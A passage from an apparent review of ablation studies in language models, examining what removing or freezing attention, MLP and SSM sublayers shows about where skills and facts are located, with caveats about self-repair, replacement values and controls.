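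Falcon's MMLU accuracy fell from 56.8 per cent to 22.4 without the SSM and 22.8 without attention, both around the level of guessing. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 40 per cent to 3 without the SSM and 0 without attention. Softmax attention is apparently much more important for these tasks than for predicting Wikipedia text. This may be because a prompt with several worked examples requires the model to look up exact details, which a fixed-size running summary may not retain.

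### Random removal and the effect of depth

To see whether the type of component mattered, Borobia and colleagues removed randomly chosen blocks from Qwen3.5 in five trials. Removing 18 random blocks gave an average perplexity of about 1.75 million, compared with 268,337 for removing the 18 linear-attention blocks. Removing six random blocks gave an average of 41,154, compared with 625 for the six softmax-attention blocks.

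The six-block comparison is misleading because one of the five random trials removed the first block and had a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. Without that trial, removing random blocks did less damage than removing the softmax-attention blocks.

The same problem affects the comparison with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pure transformer that also has 24 blocks. Randomly removing six blocks multiplied its perplexity by about 641,000, 119 times the increase in the hybrid. With 18 blocks removed, the increase was 20 times the hybrid's. The researchers suggest that the surviving type of mixer in a hybrid partly compensates for the missing blocks. But a few trials with very large increases can dominate averages like these, and the removed blocks again included MLPs. The result is a reason to test more hybrids, but it isn't good evidence that two kinds of mixer make a model more robust.

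Depth had a clearer effect. Removing the SSM from the first third of Falcon's blocks lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.8 to 25.5 per cent, while removing it from the last third lowered accuracy only to 53.8. Removing attention from the same thirds lowered accuracy to 27.8 and 55.3 per cent. GSM8K was an exception, with accuracy falling to 4 per cent without attention in the first third and to zero without it in the middle third, although these tests used only 50 problems.

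### Why many attention sublayers are dispensable

Falcon shows what happens when a model loses all its softmax attention but keeps another mixer, whereas the compression experiments on pure transformers always leave many attention sublayers in place. Suppose three attention sublayers can each carry the information about Seattle from "Needle" to "downtown". Removing any one changes nothing, since two routes remain, but removing all three stops the information from reaching "downtown". So even if each sublayer is dispensable on its own, they may not all be dispensable together.

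The selection rule helps too. In the 2024 experiments it usually removed attention from the deeper blocks first, after earlier sublayers had already moved much of the information that later ones would use. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) gives some support for this account in GPT-2. For each attention output a, the study trained a linear map to produce an estimate â from the stream before attention at the same position. It defined redundancy as

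R = 1 − ‖a − â‖ / ‖a‖,

so R is 1 when the estimate is perfect. The average was 0.84 for the small GPT-2 and 0.92 for the medium one, and middle layers reached 0.97 to 0.99. Attention in those layers mostly adds something that the model could have calculated without looking at other positions. Deleting the sublayer removes that predictable part as well, however, and later MLPs may need it. A high average could also hide the few tokens for which attention supplies something new.

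*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers another explanation: some heads direct their attention to the sink at the first token when no other token is useful to them. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, likewise mention sparse attention patterns, along with small attention outputs and token vectors that have become too similar. They also found the redundancy in randomly initialised models, which have learned no skills to duplicate. Low scores may therefore partly reflect how little attention changes the stream by design, rather than spare copies of learned abilities.

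Removing attention does more damage when a task needs information from the whole text at one position. E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral 7B trained for search, represents a text by a vector. He and colleagues found that removing eight attention sublayers lowered its average retrieval score from 58.9 to 53.4, while removing eight MLPs lowered it only to 56.8, the reverse of the result for writing. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) suggests that removing attention stops the model from gathering the context into its representation of the text. Consistent with this, removing attention did less harm to models that averaged all tokens' vectors than to models that used only the last token's vector.

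## Training models without MLPs or with frozen attention

Deleting a sublayer after training shows how much the finished model relies on it, but not whether a transformer needs that kind of sublayer at all, because the other weights developed with it in place. Researchers can test whether a part is needed by leaving it out, or freezing it at random values, before training starts. Small models without MLPs can learn to predict text almost as well as standard ones if they have extra attention sublayers. Models whose Q and K matrices stay random can still learn to retrieve information from their context, but models whose attention patterns don't depend on the text cannot.

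### Equal depth, equal compute and equal size

In July 2026, Ndubuaku and colleagues at the company Cactus Compute trained language models whose blocks contain only attention. The main model has 20 blocks, a residual stream 512 numbers wide and 24 million parameters. Removing the MLPs from a standard transformer changes its parameter count, the compute it needs and the number of non-linear steps at once, so the researchers compared this model with three standard transformers, each equal to it in one respect.

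| What is equal | Blocks in the standard model | Parameters in the standard model | Its lead in nats | Perplexity without MLPs, relative to the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87 million | 0.470 | 1.60 times |
| Training compute | 9 | 43 million | 0.263 | 1.30 times |
| Parameters | 4 | 24 million | 0.0055 | 1.006 times |

The researchers trained every model on 105 billion tokens of synthetic text consisting of questions, written-out reasoning and answers. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design because a shared rate would have favoured one of them.

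At equal depth, the attention-only model has 72 per cent fewer parameters, so the 0.470-nat gap reflects both its lack of MLPs and its smaller size. At equal compute, the standard model still has 1.8 times as many parameters, because part of attention's computation compares positions with one another and uses no weights. When both models have the same number of parameters, the gap almost disappears.

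The small gap that remains is probably real. Two pairs of runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 0.0055 and 0.0054 nats, while two equivalent versions of one model differed by 0.0015 nats. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable near the end of training and finished 0.049 nats behind.

But matching the parameters favours the attention-only model in other ways. It has 20 blocks, compared with four in the standard model, and needs about twice as much computation per token. The standard model has so few blocks because the researchers kept its width at 512. They varied the depth of the attention-only model and found 20 blocks best, but they report no such search for the standard model. A narrower, deeper standard model might have done better.

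The gap also shrank with more training, from 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens to 0.019 after 30 billion. With training fixed at 31.5 billion tokens, it stayed near 0.02 nats in models with 16 to 57 million parameters, not counting the token vectors. These models are much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, and Ndubuaku and colleagues expect a wider gap in larger models trained on text that requires more factual knowledge.

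*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) reports a similar result for somewhat larger models. An attention-only model with 122 million parameters had a loss of 4.19 nats on Wikipedia text, compared with 4.13 for a GPT-2 model with 124 million. It predicted the last word of a passage correctly 38 per cent of the time, and GPT-2 did so 40 per cent of the time. On another text collection, the attention-only model had the lower loss, 5.52 against 5.75.

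Extra attention can also replace MLPs outside language modelling. Tomar (2026), in *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?*, trained a small network to find the object that a phrase describes in a picture. On one dataset, leaving out the network's four MLPs lowered accuracy by 0.52 percentage points. Doubling the number of attention blocks restored the parameter count and raised accuracy to 0.26 points above the version with MLPs. But a large pretrained model with its own MLPs had already processed the picture and the phrase, so the small network may have had little left to compute.

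### The remaining gap and a failed prediction

Ndubuaku and colleagues compared the two equal-sized models on each part of the synthetic documents to find out where MLPs still help. Positive numbers in the table mean the standard model did better.

| Part of the document | Share of tokens | Gap after 31 billion tokens | Gap after 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 5.8% | 0.052 | 0.038 |
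| Reasoning | 57.2% | 0.008 | −0.004 |
| Answer | 35.9% | 0.011 | −0.007 |

The models have the least context when predicting the question. After 31 billion tokens, the gap per token on questions was about five times the average, but questions have so few tokens that they contributed only about a quarter of the total gap. After 105 billion tokens, the question was the only part where the standard model still led. Nearly all these documents were also in the training data, so the comparison helps show where the gap is but does not measure how well the models predict new text.

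Before taking the measurements, the researchers wrote down a prediction that the gap would be largest on answers to memorisation exercises, as it should be if MLPs are the main store of facts. But by the end of training, the attention-only model was slightly ahead on those answers too. Their prediction that repeating documents more often would affect the two designs differently also failed.

They then revised their explanation. If MLPs help mainly when the context offers little useful information, the gap should be larger on ordinary web text, which contains less worked reasoning. Before starting the run, they registered a prediction of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on a collection of educational web pages. The measured gap was 0.040 nats, a 4 per cent difference in perplexity and roughly double the gap of about 0.02 on synthetic text after a similar amount of training. A successful prediction is better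 evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards, but this one rests on a single pair of models, and the bottom of its range was no higher than the gap already seen on synthetic text.

Ndubuaku and colleagues interpret the gap as a deficit in knowledge stored in the weights. The gap could also arise because the attention-only model can compute less from a short context. When the model has only one token to read, it can attend only to that token, and they prove that the whole network then becomes a linear map apart from some rescaling. MLPs would add non-linear computation at those positions. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

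The benchmark results also depend on the training text. After training on the synthetic documents, the attention-only model answered 74.2 per cent of science questions correctly when given a passage containing the answer, compared with 66.1 per cent for the standard model. The standard model was better at predicting the last word of a passage, scoring 13.4 per cent against 11.1. But after training on web text, the attention-only model did better on that test, scoring 20.3 per cent against 18.1. A task that seems to require recall from the weights may become easier to solve from context when the training text is more like the test.

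### Storage in the attention output matrix

The finding that matters most for ablation concerns the weights themselves. Ndubuaku and colleagues followed each matrix through training using its stable rank,

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

where the σs are the sizes of the matrix's components from a singular value decomposition, and σ₁ is the largest. Four components of equal size give a stable rank of 4. If one has size 3 and the other three have size 1, it is only 12/9, or about 1.3. A higher value means that the matrix spreads its effect over more directions.

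In every model, the stable rank of Q and K settled within the first quarter of training. The stable rank of the matrices that write content to the residual stream kept rising until the learning rate began to fall. This happened in the MLP's down matrix in standard models and in the attention output matrix O in models without MLPs, where O is the only matrix that can write to the stream.

Ndubuaku and colleagues take this to mean that storage moves to O when the MLPs are absent. Rank is only indirect evidence of stored knowledge, and they did not delete parts of O to see which facts the model lost. But theory supports the idea that attention matrices can do this job. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse a matrix that stores pairs of tokens as

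W = Σ u(y) e(x)ᵀ,

where e(x) is the vector for an input x, u(y) is the vector for its answer y, and the sum runs over all the pairs. Suppose the matrix stores "Canada, Ottawa" and "France, Paris", all vectors have length one, and the dot product of the two country vectors is 0.1. Multiplying W by the vector for Canada gives the vector for Ottawa plus 0.1 times the vector for Paris, so Ottawa wins. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, which keeps this interference small. A matrix of d by d weights can therefore store far more than d pairs, and the number grows almost in proportion to d².

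Nichani and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact in a synthetic task if it has enough attention weights or enough MLP weights. The number required grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The theorem doesn't show which of these two solutions ordinary training will find. The result is consistent with the growing rank of O, since each stored pair adds another component to the matrix.

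### Attention frozen at random values

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, ran the converse experiment, training a standard Llama-style model and three altered versions. The first kept Q and K at their random starting values and trained everything else, including V. The second, called MixiT, mixed information between positions using a random matrix that was the same for every input. The third kept the MLPs at random values and trained attention.

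| Test | Standard | Random Q and K | Fixed mixing (MixiT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the partner of a token, accuracy | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following repeated tokens, accuracy | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers, accuracy | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging whether a review is positive, accuracy | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Educational web text, loss in nats | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
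| Wikipedia text, loss in nats | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

In the retrieval test, the model reads up to 30 pairs of tokens, then one token from a pair, and has to give its partner. The second test chains such steps. Given "adcada", the model goes from the last "a" back to the previous "a" and takes the letter after it, "d". It then goes from that "d" back to the earlier "d" and takes the letter after it, "c", which is the answer after two steps.

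Transformers usually solve these tasks with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came after it. Dong and colleagues found that such heads formed even with random Q and K, because the random matrices multiply vectors that training can change, and the model can learn vectors that give the right positions high scores. MixiT cannot do this, because its mixing matrix does not depend on the input, while the position of the right answer does. Retrieval therefore requires attention patterns that depend on the text, but not necessarily trained Q and K matrices. Training them still helps, since accuracy with random Q and K fell sooner as the number of pairs increased.

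A fixed pattern can be enough for addition because the corresponding digits are always in the same positions. Judging a review may require little more than an overall impression of its words. Predicting ordinary text is harder, and fixed mixing raised perplexity 2.8-fold on web text and 2.6-fold on Wikipedia compared with the standard model. Random Q and K raised it by 12 per cent on web text and 34 per cent on Wikipedia. Dong and colleagues call random Q and K competitive, which seems fair for web text but generous for Wikipedia.

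The version with random MLPs scored 100 per cent on retrieval and 99.9 per cent on following repeated tokens. It did much worse at memorising 262,144 random pairs, recalling only 19 per cent of them. The standard model recalled all of them, the version with random Q and K recalled 69 per cent, and MixiT recalled 67 per cent.

That last version had half as many trainable weights as the standard model, but this does not explain the whole loss. It also stored less per trained weight, at 1.13 bits compared with 2.25 for the model with random Q and K and at least 2.98 for the standard model. The last figure is a minimum because the standard model might have been able to store more pairs than the test contained. Freezing Q and K removed only about 8 per cent of the trainable weights, yet recall fell by 31 percentage points. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs do most of the memorising and that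 trained attention makes them better at it.

### Combining parts from different stages of training

A more direct way to find where a model stores what it memorises is to swap its parts. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained one-layer models on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences. The sequences had no pattern, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. Halfway through training, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones. By the end, the models had memorised many of the new sequences and forgotten the old ones.

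They then combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights saved just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance. The saved MLP weights must therefore have kept information about these sequences that the later attention weights could use.

The other experiments suggest that the parts work together because attention learned a general way of passing on which sequence the model is reading, and could reuse it for the second set. Many heads attended to fixed sets of positions. Given the attention output, a simple classifier could tell 1,000 unfamiliar sequences apart with over 80 per cent accuracy, compared with well below 50 per cent given the MLP output. The models also memorised the second set faster than the first. Models whose attention weights stayed at zero throughout training failed to learn the sequences.

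Nguyen and colleagues do not report the reverse exchange, combining the old attention with the new MLP, which would test whether the old attention works equally well for sequences it was not trained on. An above-chance score is also consistent with attention storing part of the information.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a similar swap under stricter control. The experimenters built an MLP that stores a set of pairs, froze it and trained a one-layer transformer around it. They then replaced the MLP with one that stores different pairs. If the transformer gives the new answers, they must come from the MLP and not from the attention weights. With large enough MLPs, accuracy on the new pairs exceeded 99 per cent.

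To get this result, they made the transformer and the MLP use the same token vectors, removed the residual connections, froze the rescaling before the MLP, and fixed V and O so that these matrices passed information on unchanged. Together these restrictions were sufficient, although not all of them may be necessary. Training could otherwise have stored the pairs in V and O. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, the facts were stored in the token vectors instead. Where a small transformer stores facts therefore depends partly on which weights training can change.

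### Moving MLPs to chosen depths

Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, tested whether every block needs an MLP. They trained models with 285 million to 1.2 billion parameters, leaving the MLPs out of some blocks and widening the rest to keep the total size the same. The wider MLPs were in consecutive blocks at the start, middle or end of the model.

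Concentrating the MLPs in 10 to 30 per cent of the blocks usually made the model worse, but keeping them in 70 per cent often made it slightly better than the standard design. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, which has 40 blocks, average performance improved by 1.29 per cent with the MLPs in the middle, 0.69 per cent with them at the start and 0.52 per cent with them at the end. These relative changes are small. On a test of factual questions, the middle placement improved performance by 3.06 per cent.

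The middle placement leaves the first six and last six blocks without MLPs. Deletion experiments have shown that a trained model can fail without its early MLPs, yet a model trained without them does just as well. Ikeda and colleagues did not score long generated text, so this comparison is based only on prediction and task accuracy.

They also calculated an importance score for the MLP in each block, which was highest around the middle. This is weaker evidence than the direct comparison of placements. To calculate the score, they divided any loss in performance equally among the blocks without MLPs, then averaged over the models in which a given block had none. Middle blocks lack an MLP mostly in models whose MLPs are concentrated in few blocks, and those models do worse anyway. The middle would therefore tend to score highly even if only the number of MLPs mattered, not their position.

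### How far the division of labour is necessary

The evidence that MLPs store information differs from the evidence that attention routes it. Standard training tends to produce models that store information in their MLPs, but Ndubuaku and colleagues' models did almost as well without MLPs when they had enough attention weights. Their output matrices seem to have taken over the storage.

The larger size of MLPs is unlikely to be the only cause of this tendency, because Dong and colleagues' model with random MLPs also memorised less per trained weight. However, that model had to work around its random MLPs and had no extra attention sublayers to replace them. A fairer test of storage would train models with and without MLPs, but with the same number of parameters, to memorise the same random pairs.

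Attention's role in routing is closer to a necessity, since retrieval from context fails when the attention pattern cannot respond to the text. But the model does not need a particular set of Q and K matrices, because training can adapt the other weights to random ones. Attention can also store information, so damage to O could remove knowledge as well as interrupt the flow of information. In a model without MLPs, much of that knowledge would probably be in O.

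## What an ablation can and cannot show about where a skill is located

Most ablation experiments rest on the inference that if skill S disappears when part P of a model is removed, S is in P. The result supports only a weaker claim, that the rest of the model cannot perform S without P. P may contain the skill, but it may also supply an input that the skill needs or keep the whole model working, or the value that replaces P may itself cause damage. If S survives the removal, that does not show that S is located elsewhere, because other parts may have taken over work that P normally does.

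### Parts that a skill needs but that do not contain it

Copying from earlier text is a useful test case because researchers know that transformers usually do it with induction heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured this ability with prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Nothing in the weights can help predict random tokens, so a low loss on the second half must come from copying. In GPT-2 small, the average loss was 12.61 nats on the first half and 0.21 on the second. Wang calls the difference the induction gain and reports how much of it each ablation destroys.

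Freezing 1,000 MLP neurons (2.7 per cent of the total) at their average outputs destroyed 19.5 per cent of the gain in GPT-2 small, while freezing 1,000 random neurons destroyed 0.1 per cent. Wang had chosen the neurons whose output directions best matched the directions that the five strongest induction heads read. Copying depends on these neurons but cannot happen inside them, because an MLP neuron receives input from only one position. They probably prepare what the heads read. For a skill such as arithmetic, no such argument rules out either the attention or the MLP sublayers, and a reader could easily mistake the same result for proof of where the skill is located.

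A part can also matter to one skill because the model needs it for everything it does. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied how a small four-block model closes the angle bracket in "< u , v >". They identified the pieces of the last block's attention output matrix O that the model used for this. Deleting all but one lowered the probability of the closing bracket only from 54.7 to 49.8 per cent, whereas deleting the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. They think this piece matters because it sets the usual size of the activations, not because it does anything sophisticated with brackets. Super weights in the MLP may be similar.

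### Backups and self-repair

An ablation measures the net effect of removing a component, including any changes the removal causes in the rest of the model. Suppose an attention head adds 5 to the logit of the right answer, and a later head adds 3 more than usual when the first one is missing. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit by only 2, although that head contributed 5.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares two measures of a sublayer's effect in a model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The first converts the sublayer's own output into logits and records how much it adds to the model's preferred answer. The second replaces that output with one from another prompt and records how far the answer's logit falls. For most prompts and layers, this ablation lowered the logit by less than the sublayer had added, even though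 it also disturbs every later sublayer that uses the output. In one example, after the attention in layer 18 was ablated, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more than before. This compensation was only partial, and it cannot come from practice at working with missing parts, because the developers trained the model without dropout.

Wang's results show how much the apparent importance of the same kind of head can vary between models. Wang first compared the directions that each head writes to with the directions that later heads read, linked heads whose directions matched unusually closely, and divided the resulting network into groups. In each model, one group contained most or all of the five strongest induction heads. The table gives the percentage of the induction gain that each ablation destroyed.

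| Model | Five strongest induction heads | Rest of their group | Whole group | Random heads outside the group, equal in number to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 63.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

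Values above 100 per cent mean that the model predicted the copy worse than the original. Wang treats the GPT-Neo result as a caveat rather than evidence, because ablating random heads did so much damage in that model. The highest value for the five heads in the other models is 60.8 per cent.

In GPT-2 medium, removing only the five heads has little effect, but removing them along with the rest of the group destroys 18 percentage points more of the gain than removing the rest alone. The heads' measured importance depends on what else is present, which is one of the non-additive effects that make single removals hard to interpret.

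Either self-repair or ordinary redundancy could explain these figures. Wang measured the final loss but not how the surviving heads changed, so some of them may already have been copying before the ablation. Five heads are also a smaller share of a larger model, 3.5 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small but 0.7 per cent in GPT-2 large. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the five heads mattered far more in Pythia 2.8B, which has 1,024 heads.

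### The value that replaces the deleted part

Setting a component's weights to zero usually sets its output to zero, a value the rest of the model may never have received from it in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the resulting harm into two effects. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or produce activations that are inconsistent with one another.

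Researchers have several replacements to choose from. Mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resampling uses its output on another input. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)).

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction for input x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L is a loss that measures how far apart they are. No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average than the best constant a. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss cannot be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. Any extra harm from zero, mean or resampled values must therefore come from spoofing.

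Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". As a reference, they also replaced each component's output with the output it produces when the same sentence has different names. This removes the relevant information but keeps most of the context.

| Replacement | Harm from optimal ablation as a percentage of harm from this method (median) | Rank correlation with the reference method |
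|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100 | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the harm from zeroing was spoofing. Zeroing also changed the components' apparent order of importance, as the lower correlation shows, so correcting all the scores by the same factor would not solve the problem. These results cover one small model and one task. Optimal ablation can also mislead when most prompts in a task have the same answer, because the best constant may help produce that answer and make a necessary component look dispensable.

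How much the replacement value matters depends on the unit ablated. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) replaced the values of randomly chosen attention neurons with zero, the neuron's mean, or its most common value, called the peak. With half of Mistral 7B's attention neurons ablated, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1 per cent to 51.3 with peak values, 49.7 with means and 48.0 with zeros. The three results are close because most of these neurons have values that centre on zero. But peak values did worse than zeros when 90 per cent of RoBERTa's attention neurons were ablated, with an accuracy of 6.4 per cent compared with 11.2.

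After resampling, Mistral's accuracy was only 17.9 to 27.0 per cent. Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, whereas Li and Janson took them from other prompts in the same task. Two studies that report "resampling" may therefore involve very different amounts of spoofing.

Wang froze components at their means for a related reason. Later parts of the model are adjusted to a component's average output, which zeroing also removes. Zeroing could therefore bias comparisons between sublayers. If an MLP has a larger average output than an attention sublayer, zeroing it may do more harm even when both carry equally useful information about the input. Repeating the sublayer removals with mean values would show how much of the MLP's greater apparent importance remains. Some of it probably would remain, since the keystone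 neurons that Ji and colleagues found were just as critical when averages replaced their activations.

### Scores that choose what to delete

Testing every component by ablation takes a lot of compute, so many methods first use a faster score to pick candidates. One common score is the size of the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weights changed slightly. Removing a component is a large change, so its effect can be very different from what the gradient suggests. For example, if the loss is (w − 3)² and training has reached w = 3, the gradient is zero, but setting the weight to zero raises the loss from 0 to 9.

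Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, compared gradient size with the effect of ablation in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye replaced the output of each of a model's 16 attention heads and four MLPs with its average, and recorded the drop in accuracy on lists longer than those in training. Over ten training runs per task, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.73 for reversal but only 0.32 for sorting, with one sorting run at −0.11.

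In that run, ablating two components with small gradients and large causal effects lowered accuracy from 65.0 to 33.0 per cent, while ablating two with large gradients and small causal effects raised it to 68.5 per cent. The drop was partly expected, because Ye had picked the first two components partly for the damage that ablating them did, but their gradients had not identified them as important. The published pruning results on longer lists come from one run per task, and the run used for sorting had the worst correlation.

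Ye also argues that components with large gradients and small causal effects are unpredictable, because removing them is harmless in most runs and disastrous in others. This claim rests mainly on one run, in which removing them lowered accuracy on lists of ordinary length by 39 percentage points. In the other eight sorting runs with results, accuracy changed by no more than nine points in either direction, and it rose in five of them.

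Raw gradient size is a poor basis for comparing attention with MLPs. Ye measured it on one matrix per component, and the MLP matrix has 16 times as many weights as a head's slice of V, which tends to make its total gradient larger. This difference in matrix size does not explain the main result, since most of the components whose gradients were too large for their importance in the sorting task were attention heads.

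MathNeuro and selective pruning choose what to delete by activity instead of gradients, but they too assign scores before deleting anything. A set chosen this way can also include weights that don't contribute to the effect. If a list of 1,000 weights contains one super weight, deleting the list will wreck the model, and the other 999 will appear to be part of the cause. Deleting random halves of the list would help show that they aren't.

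### Locating a fact and editing it

Successfully editing a fact does not confirm that researchers have found where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to MLPs in the middle blocks of GPT-2 XL, then changed facts by editing an MLP there. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, the MLP with the largest tracing effect should be the best one to edit. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that the tracing results did not predict which MLP was best to edit.

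One explanation is that tracing is an unreliable way of finding facts. Another is that an edit can leave the stored fact unchanged and add a signal elsewhere that overrides it, as SCALPEL's trained edits may do. In either case, a successful edit is weak evidence about where the original information was stored.

Later work bears on both explanations. Li and Janson report that optimal ablation identifies the components involved in factual recall better than earlier methods, so some of the mismatch may come from the noise that Meng and colleagues used for tracing. Knowing more accurately where a fact passes through the model still does not necessarily show the best place to change it. Bushnaq and colleagues offer a more direct counterexample, though in a very small model. They used their account of its weights to rewrite by hand the part involved in predicting emotions, and the model changed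 as they intended. This suggests that location can guide editing when researchers understand what the weights do, but it is a proof of concept that did not compare many possible locations.

### Double dissociation

An ablation may harm one skill more than another because the first is more fragile, so unequal harm does not show that the two skills have different locations. For example, random damage to Qwen3-8B lowered its mathematics scores and left MMLU unchanged. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, and look for a double dissociation, in which one injury mainly impairs the first skill and another mainly impairs the second.

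Suppose an intact model scores 60 per cent on arithmetic and 70 per cent on factual recall. Its scores after two ablations, also invented, are as follows.

| | Arithmetic | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| After ablation A | 20 | 65 |
| After ablation B | 56 | 30 |

Arithmetic is worse after ablation A than after ablation B, while recall is worse after B than after A. If arithmetic were simply the more fragile skill, that could explain the result of A alone, but not both results. Suppose both skills depended on a single resource, and having more of it never lowered either score. The arithmetic scores would then imply that A leaves less of the resource than B does, and the recall scores would imply the opposite. The skills must therefore differ in at least one thing they depend on.

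A double dissociation between two skills does not show that they are separate modules. Suppose a model has two parts, and arithmetic gets 70 per cent of its score from the first and 30 per cent from the second, while recall gets 30 per cent from the first and 70 per cent from the second. Removing the first part mainly damages arithmetic and removing the second mainly damages recall, yet both skills use both parts. A double dissociation also does not show what each part does. An ablation that damages arithmetic might remove the arithmetic itself or only the attention heads that bring the numbers to it.

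Merullo and colleagues compared two edits that form a double dissociation. The curvature edit mainly harmed arithmetic and left word sorting unchanged, while BalancedSubnet did the reverse. Both edits changed only MLP weights, so a double dissociation between two skills does not require one to be in attention and the other in the MLPs.

Results from Mistral 7B come close to a double dissociation between attention and MLPs. Removing attention did more harm to a version trained for search, and removing MLPs did more harm to a version trained to write answers. But a double dissociation has to occur within one model, and these results come from two versions. The selective pruning by Li, Sun and Weng did not show a double dissociation either, because it separated mathematics from coding in only one direction.

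### Controls for a claim about location

A random ablation of equal size shows whether the chosen weights matter more than others. The random set should come from the same kinds of matrix and the same blocks, because weights in different places do different amounts of damage. This can be difficult to arrange. In Wang's experiments on Pythia 2.8B, the induction group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads and more than half of the heads in many blocks. A control set with the same number of heads per block had to include 222 heads from the group, and ablating it destroyed 90.5 per cent of the gain. Ablating random heads from outside the group, chosen without regard to block, destroyed 2.9 per cent. The group looks unremarkable compared with the first control and decisive compared with the second, but neither control is a fair test on its own.

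Ablations of the same size can do different amounts of overall damage. Wang also deleted two directions from the residual stream of Pythia 6.9B that many heads share and that mostly carry information about position. This destroyed 89.5 per cent of the induction gain, compared with 0.2 per cent for two random directions, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, multiplying perplexity by about 5,400. Deleting the two directions along which the model's activations vary most did similar overall damage, raising the loss by 8.2 nats, and destroyed 84.5 per cent of the gain. The comparison with random directions is therefore not strong evidence that the shared directions are especially important for copying in this model.

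In GPT-2 small, the same comparison favours Wang's method. Deleting its two directions removed 92.3 per cent of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, while the alternative removed 87.4 per cent and raised the loss by 7.0. A study that compares attention with MLPs needs this kind of control even more, because the two sublayers differ in size, average output and probably the number of backups they have. The researcher can increase each ablation until both produce the same loss on ordinary text, then compare the skills that remain.

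Testing a claim about fluency also requires scoring generated text. To avoid the scoring confound in the MathNeuro experiments, researchers should include retained tasks with written answers about as long as those in the target task, and score those answers for repetitive loops and coherence separately from correctness.

### Circuits smaller than a sublayer

Comparing attention with MLPs assumes that a skill divides naturally into these units. Some researchers instead look for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that together perform one task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections for researchers to follow.

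The study trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, it searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Freezing only the circuit severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

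One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP detect the opening mark and distinguish single from double, and an attention head in a later block carries the type of mark to the end of the string. Damage to either sublayer would make the model close strings wrongly, even though neither contains the whole skill.

The circuit for closing nested lists depends more on attention. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a second converts the average into a choice between "]" and "]]". Gao and colleagues used this account to predict two mistakes: an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list twice, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it only once. The full model made both mistakes. A correct prediction about new inputs is better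 evidence than an ablation alone, because it tests what the parts do as well as whether the model needs them. But the circuit also includes 48 MLP neurons in a later block that this account leaves out, so even this skill is not known to be in attention alone. Gao and colleagues also describe a mechanism with two attention heads for a third task, tracking whether a variable is a set or a string.

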